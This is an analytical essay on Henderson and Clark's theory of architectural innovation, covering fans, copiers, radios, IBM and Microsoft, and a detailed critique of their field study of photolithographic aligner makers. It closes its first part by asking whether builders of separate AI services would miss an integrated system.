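# Architectural innovation: why firms organized around fixed components miss system-level redesigns, and whether separate AI services would too

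## Parts, links and four kinds of innovation

An architectural innovation changes how the parts of a product work together but keeps the basic idea behind each part. Management researchers Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark introduced the concept in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) to explain why large, technically strong companies sometimes lose a market to newcomers whose products contain almost nothing new. The paper traces these failures to the way an established firm organizes its knowledge. Its engineers understand the parts in depth, but their understanding of the links between them has become habitual and is hard to revise.

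Before Henderson and Clark's work, scholars had mostly placed innovations on a single scale from incremental to radical. Incremental innovations are small improvements to an existing product, and they tend to favor the incumbent, the firm already established in the current generation of the product. Radical innovations draw on different scientific and engineering principles, and they often let in entrants, the firms that arrive with a new generation. Henderson and Clark had cases in which a modest change to a familiar technology was disastrous for the incumbent, although on that scale such a change should have helped it.

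### Components, architecture and two kinds of knowledge

Their running example is a room fan. Its main components are the blade, the motor that drives it, the guard around the blade, the control system and the housing. They define a component as a physically distinct part of the product that performs a well-defined function and embodies one core design idea. Engineers could turn the blade in several ways, and choosing an electric motor settles the core idea. The motor they then build is one physical version of that idea, and they can make the motor stronger or smaller without changing the idea.

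A product's architecture is how its components fit and work together. A ceiling fan and a desk fan have much the same parts but different architectures.

Designing a fan therefore takes two kinds of knowledge. Component knowledge is knowledge of how each part, such as the motor, works and how to build it well. Architectural knowledge is knowledge of how the parts affect one another and fit into a whole. It includes knowing how large a motor a given blade needs, and how the motor and the housing together determine the noise.

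Henderson and Clark once tried to express this mathematically. Lenfle and Baldwin (2007), in *From Manufacturing to Design*, a history of Clark's research, describe an earlier draft that modeled the fan as a hierarchy of relationships. Component parameters *c*, such as blade length or motor power, determined system parameters, *s* = *f*(*c*). These determined performance on the dimensions that users cared about, *p* = *g*(*s*), and a utility function *U*(*p*) gave the value of the whole design. In this model, architectural knowledge is roughly knowledge of *f*. Henderson and Clark dropped the formalism before publication, and Lenfle and Baldwin judge that it was sketchy and did not hold up well under scrutiny. The published theory is entirely verbal, so it does not quantify how architectural a given innovation is.

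### The two-by-two scheme

The scheme that replaced the single scale sorts innovations by how they affect both the core ideas behind the components and the links between components.

| | Core ideas stay | Core ideas change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links stay** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialing device in place of an analog one in a telephone |
| **Links change** | Architectural: a portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans | Radical: central air conditioning |

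For a company that makes large electric ceiling fans with hidden, soundproofed motors, a better blade or a more powerful motor is an incremental innovation. Its knowledge of the parts and how they fit together remains useful. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation, and obviously so to everyone at the company, because it uses compressors and refrigerants, which require technical disciplines the company has never needed.

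The portable fan still has a blade, a motor and a control system, and the company knows how to make all of them. But the motor now sits in the room next to the blade, and the fan is much smaller. Motor size, blade dimensions and the amount of air the fan can move constrain each other in new ways, and the weight of the housing may start to affect the blade's performance. The company's component knowledge is still good, but some of its architectural knowledge is now wrong, and it can't tell this from the list of parts.

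Modular innovation, the remaining box, changes a component's core idea but leaves the links alone. The telephone is an example only to the extent that a manufacturer can replace the analog dialing device with a digital one and leave the rest of the design unchanged. According to Lenfle and Baldwin, an anonymous reviewer suggested the two-by-two layout, which left a spare box to name, and Henderson and Clark were not much interested in what went into it. Clark returned to the subject later, and he and Carliss Baldwin worked for most of the 1990s on a book about modular designs, whose parts different people can develop or replace independently as long as everyone respects the agreed interfaces. An interface is the boundary through which two components, or two firms, affect each other.

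Henderson and Clark stressed that these distinctions are matters of degree. An architectural innovation usually alters the components somewhat, and it often starts with a change in one of them, such as a reduction in size, that creates new interactions between them. They reserved the term for innovations that change the relationships between components more than the technologies inside them. The classification also depends on what a firm already knows. A portable fan is an architectural innovation for a maker of ceiling fans, but not for a company that has never made a fan, because that company has no old architecture to unlearn.

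This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the theory impossible to disprove if scholars can infer from an incumbent's collapse that the links must have changed. A fair test has to classify the innovation on technical grounds, ideally without knowing which firms won.

### Dominant design

Competent engineers can lose track of how their own product fits together. Henderson and Clark's explanation starts from the dominant design, the set of parts and the architecture that an industry has settled on and no longer reconsiders with each new product. William Abernathy and James Utterback had developed this idea in the 1970s.

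Before the automobile had a dominant design, builders tried gasoline, electric and steam engines, steering wheels and tillers, and wooden and metal bodies. Gizmodo's *About 40% of American-made cars in 1900 were steam-powered* reproduces a 1900 census count of 4,192 American vehicles, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on gasoline. According to Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?*, the best-selling car in the country at the time was a steamer, the Locomobile. By January 1914, a trade listing in Scientific American's *Motor Vehicles, 1914* had 320 gasoline car models and 60 electric ones.

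The winning design used a gasoline engine, connected it to the wheels through a transmission and a drive train, and mounted it on a frame instead of on the axles. The choice of gasoline is a core idea, and the other choices are architecture. From then on engineers took all of these choices as given, and firms competed by refining the parts. Firms stopped spending money to study alternative layouts that were no longer in contention in their market, and after that they gained mostly component knowledge.

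Industries often converge in this way to gain economies of scale, or because each buyer benefits when other buyers choose the same design. A design can win for either reason without being the best one available, so a better architecture may appear later.

Some industries never settle in this sense. Lenfle and Baldwin give the example of buildings, where floors, windows and doors have been stable ideas for hundreds of years, but designers still combine them in an enormous variety of ways, so architectural learning is routine. They conclude that the theory might hold in some settings but almost certainly not in all. It is most likely to hold where people have stopped asking how the parts should go together.

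### Xerox and RCA

Two corporate histories, which Clark had already used in an earlier paper on foreign competition, served as the puzzles for the 1990 theory.

Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier and invented its core technologies. In the mid-1970s, competitors began to offer much smaller and more reliable copiers that required little new science or engineering. Xerox had more experience than anyone, yet by Henderson and Clark's account it took Xerox almost eight years of false starts to bring out a competitive product, and in that time it lost half of its market share.

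They do not discuss a second explanation for at least part of this. Xerox had protected its copiers with more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to rival makers of plain-paper copiers. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, studied the effects of a 1975 American antitrust settlement in which Xerox agreed to license all of its copier patents. Xerox had held about 95% of the plain-paper market in 1972. Its share of net new placements, a measure of newly installed machines, fell from nearly 100% to under 20% by 1977. Mamrak compared patenting across technology classes more and less exposed to the licensing order, and estimated that the order led other firms to file about 160 additional US patent applications a year. Japanese companies accounted for almost all of the increase, and their patents became more likely to use words associated with small copiers.

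So Xerox lost its patent protection at about the time small copiers arrived, and it would probably have lost much of its market share to any capable rivals. Some of those rivals were not selling small copiers. In a shorter account of the same research, Mamrak notes that IBM and Kodak went after the high-volume customers who brought in most of Xerox's sales, while the Japanese entrants took a low-volume segment that Xerox had ignored. The halved market share is therefore weak evidence for the theory. The eight years are better evidence, because the licensing order explains how competitors got in but not why a company with all of the patents and experience found a small copier so hard to build.

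In the mid-1950s, engineers at RCA's research center built a prototype of a portable transistor radio. RCA was skilled in all its components (transistors, radio circuits, speakers and tuning devices), but it saw little reason to pursue a product that looked inferior to what it already sold. Sony, then small and fairly new, entered the American market with such a radio. RCA remained a follower even after Sony had clearly succeeded, while Sony introduced models with better sound and FM reception. Henderson and Clark add that for many years Sony built its radios with technology licensed from RCA.

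Sony's founders licensed the transistor itself from Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the American telephone company AT&T, as Millard (2023) describes in *Morita Licenses Transistor Technology*. RCA licensed its radio patents to competitors generally, and a policy statement in its magazine, Radio Age, lists a separate royalty rate for receivers that used transistors. Sony was not the first to sell a transistor radio. The Regency TR-1 went on sale in the United States in October 1954 at $49.95, according to Computer History Museum's *1952*, and Sony followed in March 1955 at $29.95.

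These details don't resolve the puzzle, and the open licensing arguably deepens it, since access to the technology can't explain why one firm won and the other lost. But they do suggest other explanations. Sony's radio was $20 cheaper than the Regency. RCA's managers may also have understood how a pocket radio fits together but misjudged how many people would want one. That would be a mistake about customers, not about links between parts. We can't tell from either history which kind of mistake it was. Henderson and Clark used the histories to pose the problem and based their case on a field study of firms that made photolithographic aligners, machines used in chip production.

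### A divided firm and a divided industry

It is tempting to summarize the theory as "modular incumbents miss architectural innovations", but "modular incumbent" can mean two different things.

It can mean one firm whose departments match the components of its product, as the fan company's blade and motor groups do. Henderson and Clark's 1990 paper covers only this situation, because its unit of analysis is a manufactured product that a single organization designs, engineers and makes.

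It can also mean an industry of separate firms, each selling one component. *Networks and innovation in a modular system* (Langlois and Robertson, 1992) examines two such industries, microcomputers and stereo equipment, and contrasts their products with the prepackaged "appliance" that a buyer takes as a unit. According to Lenfle and Baldwin, IBM's System/360 of the 1960s was the first truly modular computer line. Many IBM engineers knew the rules for connecting its parts, and some left for other companies, which began to sell parts that plugged into IBM's machines. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) examines why the industry broke up into specialists from the 1970s onward. A monopolist can also design a modular product, however, so modularity does not have to lead to a divided industry.

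A divided firm and a divided industry differ in who can change the links. The firm's management can order the blade group and the motor group to start again together, if it sees the need. Nobody has that authority over an industry, so a new architecture requires independent suppliers to agree on new interfaces or some firm to take on several of the parts itself. But an industry contains many firms that can try different things at once, and an entrant does not need an incumbent's permission to begin.

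Early opinion of divided industries was fairly favorable. Langlois and Robertson expected many specialized firms, joined only by a shared modular architecture, to out-innovate a single large company that made everything itself, because the division of labor lets each specialist improve its own part without waiting for the others. This is compatible with Henderson and Clark, since suppliers could improve the parts quickly and still be slow to change the links. But evidence about departments inside a firm can't be assumed to apply to separate companies, and researchers have since studied the two separately. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies of mirroring, the tendency of an organization's divisions and communication links to match the structure of its product. They sorted the studies into those of industries, firms and open collaborative projects,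 and found that mirroring was common but not universal in the first two groups.

The question arises again with artificial intelligence. One proposal is that advanced capabilities would come from many separately built AI services, each an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources and time. An integrated AI system might outperform any combination of these services, but its builders would have to design or train its functions together, without fixed boundaries between them. Would the builders of separate services miss such a system?

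## How an organization's routines hide a change in the links between parts

Henderson and Clark trace established firms' failure to notice system-level redesigns to ordinary working habits. Organizations build up knowledge around the tasks they repeat. Once an industry has a dominant design, its engineers spend years improving the parts of a product whose layout stays the same. New knowledge about the parts helps sell the product, so people discuss it and keep it up to date. The links between the parts don't change, so engineers have nothing new to discuss about them. They still use what they know about the links every day, but that knowledge has become part of routines they don't have to think about.

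### Channels, filters and strategies

Some of a firm's architectural knowledge becomes built into its communication channels, whether formal ones like reporting lines or informal ones like the habit of phoning a certain colleague about a certain kind of problem. A fan company with a settled design will have a blade group and a motor group, because those are the main jobs in designing a fan. If both groups report to one supervisor and meet every week, that arrangement preserves the knowledge that the blade and the motor affect each other a great deal, even if nobody at the meeting can explain why it exists.

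Some of the organization's knowledge of how parts connect is also in its information filters, the habits and rules people use to decide what matters and what to ignore. The designers of the fan's controller learn over time that they need to know a lot about the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they stop asking about materials. This saves time and is the right thing to do as long as the fan keeps its layout.

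Engineers also develop strategies for solving familiar problems. They start with whatever worked last time and don't go through all the alternatives. The fan company may have learned that the best way to make a fan quieter is to work on how the motor and the housing interact, so an engineer with a noise problem will look there first.

Henderson and Clark compare following these routines to riding a bicycle, which a practiced rider does without analyzing it. The routines are efficient because people don't have to work them out each time. For the same reason, nobody can easily list the assumptions about the product that the routines contain.

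### Failing to recognize the change

Suppose the company now starts designing a portable fan. The blade and motor groups still meet every week and have plenty to discuss. But they may be discussing the wrong things, and Henderson and Clark point out that the company may discover this only when the design fails seriously. For example, the weight of the housing may now affect the blade, but the housing designers have never had a reason to attend the meetings.

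Henderson and Clark's example stops at the meeting, but the filter and the strategy could fail in the same way. The motor might now sit close enough to the controller to heat it, which would make the motor's materials matter, but the controller group stopped asking about materials years ago. Most of the noise might now come from the blade and its guard, but the engineer with the noise problem would still start with the motor and the housing. In both cases, habits that the change made obsolete would make it harder to notice the evidence of the mistake.

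A radical innovation such as central air conditioning is easier to recognize, because a firm can hardly overlook that it lacks a whole discipline. It is also obvious that knowledge of how the old parts interact is no longer much use. The portable fan requires no new discipline, so the change is easier to miss. Henderson and Clark liken missing such a change to people's tendency to keep beliefs that new evidence should lead them to drop. They also cite research on organizations that fit bad news into familiar patterns.

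So a smaller technical change can be harder to notice than a larger one. The smaller change isn't always more dangerous, though, because a radical innovation also makes component knowledge obsolete, and a firm that notices it early may still lose.

Established aircraft makers, for example, understood that they would need expertise in jet engines. Henderson and Clark argue that these firms failed to see how the new engine would change the interactions between the engine and the rest of the plane, and that this failure was one of the factors in Boeing's rise to leadership.

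The example is weak evidence for the theory. Henderson and Clark give it one paragraph and do not name the interactions. A jet engine also uses a new core idea, so the change was not purely architectural. Boeing had been building aircraft for decades, so this is a case of one incumbent overtaking others, and the theory doesn't explain why Boeing's routines hindered it less.

### Failing to build the new product

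An organization that recognizes an architectural innovation still has to acquire the knowledge it lacks. Engineers who accept that the portable fan is a different product still don't know how heavy its housing can be. They have to stop refining a stable design and start searching among unfamiliar ones, which is hard in an organization that has divided its knowledge among specialists and relies on standard procedures.

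An entrant has to learn the new links too, but it can arrange its groups and meetings around the new product from the start. The incumbent has to work out which routines to discard while still using the others, many of which remain right, and it has no list to work from because the routines are implicit. Replacing all of them would be expensive and cause considerable friction, so managers are tempted to patch the old ones and may end up designing the new product with tools made for its predecessor.

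Henderson and Clark give the example of a car hood. In the 1970s automakers began to use a high-strength, low-alloy steel that allowed thinner and lighter body panels. One company's body engineers used their traditional methods to design a hood in this steel, and in testing the hood resonated with the engine's vibrations. When the engineers investigated, they found that the traditional methods worked well with traditional steel, although no one knew quite why. Presumably the heavier steel had kept the hood from responding to the engine, and the design rules depended on this although no one had stated it.

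The hood example is good evidence that a working routine can contain architectural knowledge that its users can't articulate. It is much weaker evidence of competitive harm, because the company caught the fault in testing, and Henderson and Clark don't report that it lost anything to a rival. The example also suggests a limit on the theory, because filters affect what people think to ask, but a test of the whole product can expose a bad link that nobody asked about. The engineers then know that something is wrong but still have to find the cause.

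Henderson and Clark assumed that a firm's structure comes to mirror its product, though they called this an approximation. They also assumed that routines become hard to change, and left later research to determine how far firms can avoid this. They suggested that cross-functional teams, then popular, might be one response.

### What the theory predicts

An incumbent's loss of market share fits almost any account of why incumbents fail. The routines theory also implies some more specific things:

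- The incumbent invests heavily in the new product and gets little for it. Managers who take the change for a routine extension have no reason to hold back, as they would if they feared cannibalizing their existing sales.
- Engineers blame customers' complaints on whatever usually went wrong with the old product.
- Engineers who examine a rival's product call it a copy of their own. They judge it by the criteria they developed for the old product, and by those criteria there is little to tell the two apart.
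- The incumbent's parts stay good, and its product is weak where they interact. The same firm should go on handling improvements to single components well.

Heavy investment with poor results is the weakest of these signs, because it can have other causes. Clark Gilbert studied how newspapers responded to the Internet. According to the summary in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change* (Kaplan and Henderson, 2005), those that saw it as a threat were more likely to invest than those that saw it as an opportunity, but they mostly reproduced their printed business online. Fear may have produced that pattern without any hidden change in the links between parts.

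Engineers at the aligner maker Kasper judged a machine from Canon to be a copy. Such a verdict is more telling because it is a specific technical misjudgment by people who have the product in front of them. It is the strongest evidence when someone recorded it before the outcome was known, since managers who look back on a failure may remember it in whatever way suits them. Even then, engineers might call a rival's product a copy because it is convenient, which raises the question of what the company rewards.

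### Incentives and ways of seeing

In *Inertia and Incentives* (2005), Henderson and Kaplan argue that a firm's incentives and its employees' ways of seeing develop together. On this view, a routine contains knowledge of what to reward as well as what to do. In an earlier draft, they set out the reasoning with algebra adapted from the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy.

In the economists' model, an employee can put effort into two kinds of action, *a*₁ and *a*₂. These produce something of value to the employer, *P* = *p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂, and something of value to the employee, *Q* = *q*₁*a*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂, which includes status and satisfaction. The firm's profit depends on the total of *P* across all employees, plus luck. The employer can't observe effort directly, so it offers a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on *P*. If everyone knows these equations and can observe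 *P* and *Q*, change is easy. A new technology alters *p*₁ and *p*₂, the employer announces a new bonus rule, and the employees adjust. The model therefore can't explain why incumbents are slow to change.

Kaplan and Henderson reply that in any moderately complex job nobody knows the equations. Managers learn over many years what useful effort looks like, and they judge it subjectively. Employees learn to trust the company's promise to reward that effort, although no court could enforce it. When the technology changes, nobody knows what kind of effort to reward, and the company has no record of rewarding the new kind. A new reward scheme for some employees can also look to the others like a breach of the old promise.

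Andersen Consulting had this problem in the late 1980s, when it hired experienced strategy consultants from outside. According to Henderson and Kaplan, the newcomers expected large rewards for individual performance, while the existing staff trusted a system that paid consultants no bonuses. Andersen tried keeping arrangements close to its old ones and even hiring strategists who resembled its existing staff, which defeated the purpose of hiring from outside. Many of the newcomers left.

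Kodak's managers knew that photography was going digital, hired electronics specialists and sold off chemical businesses. But film was so profitable that people there struggled to imagine any other legal business with such margins, and the company spent three years on hybrids of film and digital imaging that were widely considered a failure. Kodak and Andersen show how hard it can be to separate financial interests from perception, but neither case is an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense, so they don't show how engineers miss a changed link. Andersen was entering a new line of consulting, and digital imaging replaced the chemistry at the core of Kodak's product.

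Kaplan and Henderson apply the idea to the 1990 theory by reinterpreting its filters as ways of seeing that are tied to rewards. They describe two ways a warning can get lost. A junior employee may notice the problem but gain nothing by reporting it. Or the report may reach managers who were promoted for understanding the old product and who sincerely think the problem is unimportant. In the fan company, an engineer who spends a month on the weight of the housing may have little to show at a review that focuses on motors.

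This is a plausible addition, and it helps explain why a filter might survive after somebody has pointed it out. It also makes the theory harder to test, because no observation can favor incentives over perception, or the reverse, if the two always occur together. Records may help distinguish them. Engineers who kept quiet because nobody rewarded warnings would have known about the problem, and a few probably mentioned it in a memo or to a colleague. If the cause was habit, there should be no such memo. Kaplan and Henderson make a conceptual argument and did not carry out this test. They also usefully caution against treating a firm as a single mind, since it consists of people with different interests and beliefs.

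### Conflict between old and new businesses

Some incumbents see a new market clearly and still fail in it. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) describe how this happened to IBM with the personal computer and to Microsoft with the web browser. Rebecca Henderson also co-wrote the 1990 theory, so the paper partly qualifies her own earlier work. They argue that both companies had the skills for the new market and recognized its importance soon enough to respond. They attribute the trouble to assets that the old and new businesses had to share, above all the company's reputation. Choices that suited one business harmed the other, and running the two together became more costly than running them apart.

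In the late 1970s, an IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, studied every small computer on the market. Senior managers set the group up as an independent division and told it to have a product ready within a year. The division bought parts from outside suppliers, published technical details and sold through Sears and Computerland, all of which went against IBM's normal practice. By 1984 it had revenues of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company on its own. But when one of its cheaper models failed publicly, the mainframe divisions saw a threat to IBM's reputation for reliability. The sales force also resented sales that earned it no commission. By early 1985 the division had lost its independence. After that, its new products went through long internal consultation and came out later than competitors' machines.

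The timing helps separate the two explanations. If old routines had hidden the nature of the personal computer from IBM, its early machines should have been poor and its later ones better, as its engineers learned. IBM's history instead fits the conflict explanation, in which the new business does well while it is small and separate, then gets worse as it begins to interfere with the old one.

It is still compatible with Henderson and Clark. The Boca Raton group did well after managers released it from the company's usual channels and procedures, and did badly once they brought it back under them. Bresnahan and colleagues note that Richard Langlois blamed the later decline on managers who applied ideas from the mainframe business to personal computers. They offer another explanation, that IBM was putting its mainframe business first, but do not decide between the two. The records may be too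 thin to settle the question, because IBM's top committee left few papers and most of what historians know about its decisions comes from second-hand accounts and a later memoir by Bill Lowe, who led the Boca Raton group.

Microsoft's case is better documented because an antitrust suit made its internal e-mails and memos public. In April 1994 employees formally proposed building a browser, but senior managers decided to provide only the underlying connections to the Internet. Bill Gates doubted that anyone would make much money from applications built on open Internet standards, and expected Microsoft, with about 100 million users, to set the terms on which personal computers connected. A year later Gates reversed the decision. Microsoft built an Internet division of about 4,500 people, and its browser nearly matched the quality of Netscape's, the leading browser. After winning the browser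 war, Microsoft put its browser under the Windows group, whose managers feared that applications running in a browser would make Windows less important.

The proposal reached the top of the company, so no filter kept the information out. Bresnahan and colleagues call the refusal an informed and deliberate decision. But the managers judged the browser by what had made money in their existing business, which is close to what Henderson and Clark mean by judging a new product by old criteria. The economist Giovanni Dosi makes a similar objection in *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"* (2012). He accepts the histories but finds blind spots and inherited visions in them as well as conflicts. He argues that the facts hold up without the claim that each company chose rationally, and compares that claim to the reasoning of Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who believed that whatever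 happened had to be for the best.

Bresnahan and colleagues find blindness compelling as one explanation of why incumbents struggle, but they object to treating it as the only one. They also ask why a firm with the wrong routines can't set up a separate unit organized like an entrant. Henderson and Clark would answer that somebody first has to notice the need for one. IBM's managers did notice this need, and the separate unit worked until the old business objected.

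In an industry of separate suppliers, a conflict over a shared reputation would not arise in the same form, because it needs one company that owns both the old business and the new one. But a supplier that knows only its own part could still misjudge how the parts affect each other.

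## The field study of photolithography makers, 1962 to 1986

Clark formed the idea of architectural innovation from his experience with the car and ceramics industries. To see whether it held elsewhere, he and Henderson spent two years studying the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. These companies were much smaller than carmakers, and their technology changed much faster. Henderson and Clark also chose the industry because it offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms, so the sample was not neutral.

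They set out to cover every development project from 1962, when work began on the first commercial aligner, to 1986. For each project they collected research and development costs, sales revenue, and a technical and managerial history. They identified the companies and products from journals and consultants' reports, then contacted at least one member of each development team. Between March 1987 and May 1988 they interviewed more than a hundred people, including, as far as possible, the senior design engineer on each project and a senior marketing executive from each firm. They used internal company records when they could get them. Finally, they sent each company's history to the people they had interviewed and to others who knew the company well, then discussed it with them by telephone.

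That is thorough for a field study, and the checking should have caught wrong dates and misremembered specifications. But it could do little to correct for hindsight, because the people who checked the histories knew how events had turned out, and some of those events were fourteen years old by then. The published paper also contains none of the cost figures, so readers cannot check its claim that established firms nearly always invested heavily in the next generation of machines.

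### What an aligner does

A chip maker coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. Light then shines through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and changes the resist where it lands, so the chip maker can strip those areas away. The remaining resist controls where the next step adds or removes material. A chip may need as many as twenty of these rounds, and each layer has to line up with the ones below it. A machine called an aligner positions the mask over the wafer, holds both in place and exposes the resist.

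In the 1960s some factories positioned wafers by hand. Rick Heim, then a research technician at RCA, describes one in *Oral History of Rick Heim* (2012), an interview for the chip-equipment trade association SEMI. Operators looked through a magnifying glass and nudged each wafer into line with a finger.

Better aligners could print smaller features, spoil fewer wafers and process more wafers an hour. The first aligners printed features of about 15 to 20 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), and by the late 1980s some makers specified less than half a micron. Henderson and Clark argue that the core ideas stayed the same: a visible light source, a lens or other device to focus the image, an alignment system that used visible light, and a mechanical system to hold the mask and wafer. Engineers had tried X-rays and electron beams in the laboratory, but chip makers had not widely adopted them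 for full-scale production. The way the parts had to work together, however, changed four times.

| New machine | What changed | Links that became critical |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity aligner | The mask sits just above the wafer instead of touching it | Between the gap-setting mechanism and the rest of the machine, which together keep the gap accurate and stable |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors project an image of the mask onto the wafer in a continuous scan | Between the optics and the other components |
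| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto a small area, and the machine steps the wafer along to the next | Between lens field and light source, between wavelength and lens aperture, and between the stage that carries the wafer and the alignment system |
| Second-generation stepper | The machine aligns afresh at each site and uses a larger lens with a fivefold reduction | Between the lens and the mechanical system, which together control distortion |

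Simple arithmetic shows how such a link can catch out a specialist. Suppose a stepper's lens exposes an area *A* at a time on a wafer of area *W*, the resist needs energy *D* per unit of area, and the lamp delivers power *P* to the exposed area. Each exposure takes *DA*/*P*, and the wafer needs *W*/*A* exposures. If each move to a new position takes time *m*, the time per wafer is

*WD*/*P* + *mW*/*A*.

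A lens with a larger field reduces only the second term. Once the moves are quick, further gains must come from a stronger lamp, so a lens group that considers only lenses could work for years on the wrong problem.

The lens also affects the stage. In standard optics, the smallest feature a lens can print is roughly proportional to λ/*NA*, where λ is the wavelength and the numerical aperture *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. The depth over which the image stays sharp is roughly proportional to λ/*NA*². Doubling the aperture halves the smallest printable feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter, so the stage has to hold the wafer much more precisely.

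The claim that the core ideas never changed is most doubtful for the scanning projection aligner, or scanner. Contact and proximity aligners printed the mask's shadow, whereas the scanner formed an image with a convex and a concave mirror (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *Proximity Aligner and Projection Aligner*, 2022). Henderson and Clark's phrase "a lens or other device" is broad enough to cover both methods, but under a stricter definition the scanner might count as a new core idea.

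Independent evidence suggests that the links changed as well. *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip* (Invention & Technology, 1999) recounts that Perkin-Elmer built a projection printer with 16 lenses before it made the scanner. The lenses gave a true image only over a narrow range of wavelengths, so most of the light from the 1,000-watt lamp was wasted. They also let through too little visible light for operators to align the wafer, so Perkin-Elmer had to add night-vision equipment developed for the Vietnam War. The choice of lenses had created problems for both the lamp and the alignment system. Components interacted in scanners too. *New Generation Of 1:1 Optical Projection Mask Aligners* (King and Muraski, 1979) reports that printing two-micron features in production required better optics, temperature control, vibration control and alignment all at once.

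### Who led each generation

Henderson and Clark give each leading firm's share of cumulative sales from 1962 to 1986, adjusted for inflation.| Generation | Leader | Other firms listed |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligners | Cobilt, 44% | Kasper, 17% |
| Proximity aligners | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanners | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21%; Cobilt, under 1% |
| First-generation steppers | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10%; Canon, 9%; Kasper, 7% |
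| Second-generation steppers | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12%; Perkin-Elmer, under 1% |

They warn that the measure is distorted because all five kinds of machine were still on sale. The distortion is worst for second-generation steppers, which were early in their commercial life in 1986, so Nikon's 70% covers only the first years of that market.

As the theory predicts, no firm in the table leads two generations. But the table leaves out the industry's first leader, Kulicke and Soffa, which introduced the first commercially successful aligner in 1965 and held nearly all of a very small market for nine years. By 1974 Cobilt and Kasper had replaced it. They also sold contact aligners, so Kulicke and Soffa lost its lead without any change of architecture.

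Heim was one of the customers Kulicke and Soffa lost. When he went looking for an aligner in 1968, its machine still relied largely on manual loading. Kasper's machine suited a production line better, and Kasper agreed to add a rotating mask holder. One sale doesn't explain how a company lost a whole market, but it shows that an entrant could win business with incremental improvements. Some turnover among leaders would probably have happened even without architectural change. A proper test would compare how incumbents fared with and without such change. The 1990 paper doesn't make this comparison, but Henderson attempted it in a 1993 statistical study.

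The generations also overlapped. Perkin-Elmer was selling scanners before proximity aligners came into wide use. Pieczulewski's 1995 MIT thesis, *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*, reports that Canon's proximity aligner was good enough for many chip makers to choose it over more expensive scanners and steppers. Canon therefore led the proximity aligner generation by selling a cheaper alternative to more technically advanced machines. This is rather different from Henderson and Clark's summary, in which each of the four changes put a new entrant at the head of the industry.

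### Kasper and the gap

Henderson and Clark describe Kasper's case in the most detail. The company started in 1968, and by 1973 it was small but profitable and supplied about half the market for contact aligners. In those five years, its skilled designers reduced the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns to five.

Contact printing pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. In 1973 Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also hold the mask slightly away from the wafer. Nearly half of the aligners Kasper sold from 1974 onward had this feature, but customers rarely used it.

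The problem was in the mechanism that set the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, this mechanism separates them only while the operator lines them up. The two surfaces then touch during the exposure, which makes them parallel, so a slightly inaccurate or unsteady mechanism hardly affects the print.

In a proximity aligner, the mechanism must hold the mask at a precise height above the wafer, without touching it, and keep the two parallel throughout the exposure. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives the gap as 10 to 20 microns. Light spreads as it crosses the gap, and the blur grows roughly with √(λ*g*), where λ is the wavelength and *g* is the width of the gap. At a wavelength of 0.4 microns, this comes to 2 microns for the narrower gap and 2.8 for the wider one. A tilted mask will therefore print sharper lines on one side of the wafer than on the other. How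 well the mechanism holds the gap depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

Kasper's managers treated the proximity aligner as a routine addition to the product line. Their engineers made small changes to the existing mechanism, but the modified mechanism was neither accurate nor stable enough.

Customers complained of misalignment, which could come from the gap mechanism or from distortions introduced while the chip maker processed the wafer. Kasper's staff believed that processing had caused most of the trouble with their contact aligners, so they blamed it again. They were sure the gap mechanism was adequate and spent little time improving it.

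When Canon introduced a proximity aligner, a team at Kasper evaluated it and concluded that it was a copy of a Kasper machine. It had the same components and did the same things. The team used criteria that Kasper had developed for contact aligners. Those criteria gave little weight to the gap mechanism, so the team missed the redesign of that mechanism that made Canon's machine better.

The two incidents are close to what the routines theory predicts, and they are the best evidence in the study, though a dated memo would make that evidence stronger. Henderson and Clark put the words "merely a copy" in quotation marks but don't identify who wrote or said them, or when. Kasper left the industry in 1981, six years before the interviews began, so Henderson and Clark probably depended on the memories of former employees. They also acknowledge that Kasper lacked some component knowledge, because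 it didn't know how to build a more accurate gap mechanism, so its failure was not entirely about the links between components.

Automatic alignment may also have helped Canon win. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Kasper and Canon both released proximity aligners in 1974, and in 1977 Canon launched the first machine that aligned the mask automatically with a laser scanner. Yield and productivity rose, and results no longer depended on the operator's skill. Henderson and Clark date the wide use of proximity aligners to the late 1970s, which fits the automatic machine better than the 1974 one. They also list difficulty with automatic alignment, trouble running a high-volume factory, and rapid changes of top management among the other causes of Kasper's decline. It would help to know whether buyers of Canon's 1974 machine, which lacked the laser system, used it in proximity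 mode more than Kasper's customers used theirs, but neither source gives a figure.

Heim, who worked in field service, engineering and marketing at Kasper from 1969 to 1978, gave SEMI a different account. Cutler-Hammer bought Kasper, and then Eaton bought Cutler-Hammer. By the time he left, the combined business also made wire bonders, ion implanters and wafer inspection stations, and he felt that aligners no longer got enough attention. Computervision, which owned Cobilt, was suing Kasper over patents and had begun to go after Kasper's customers. He also thought that American suppliers had supported their Japanese customers so poorly that those customers had to develop their own machines.

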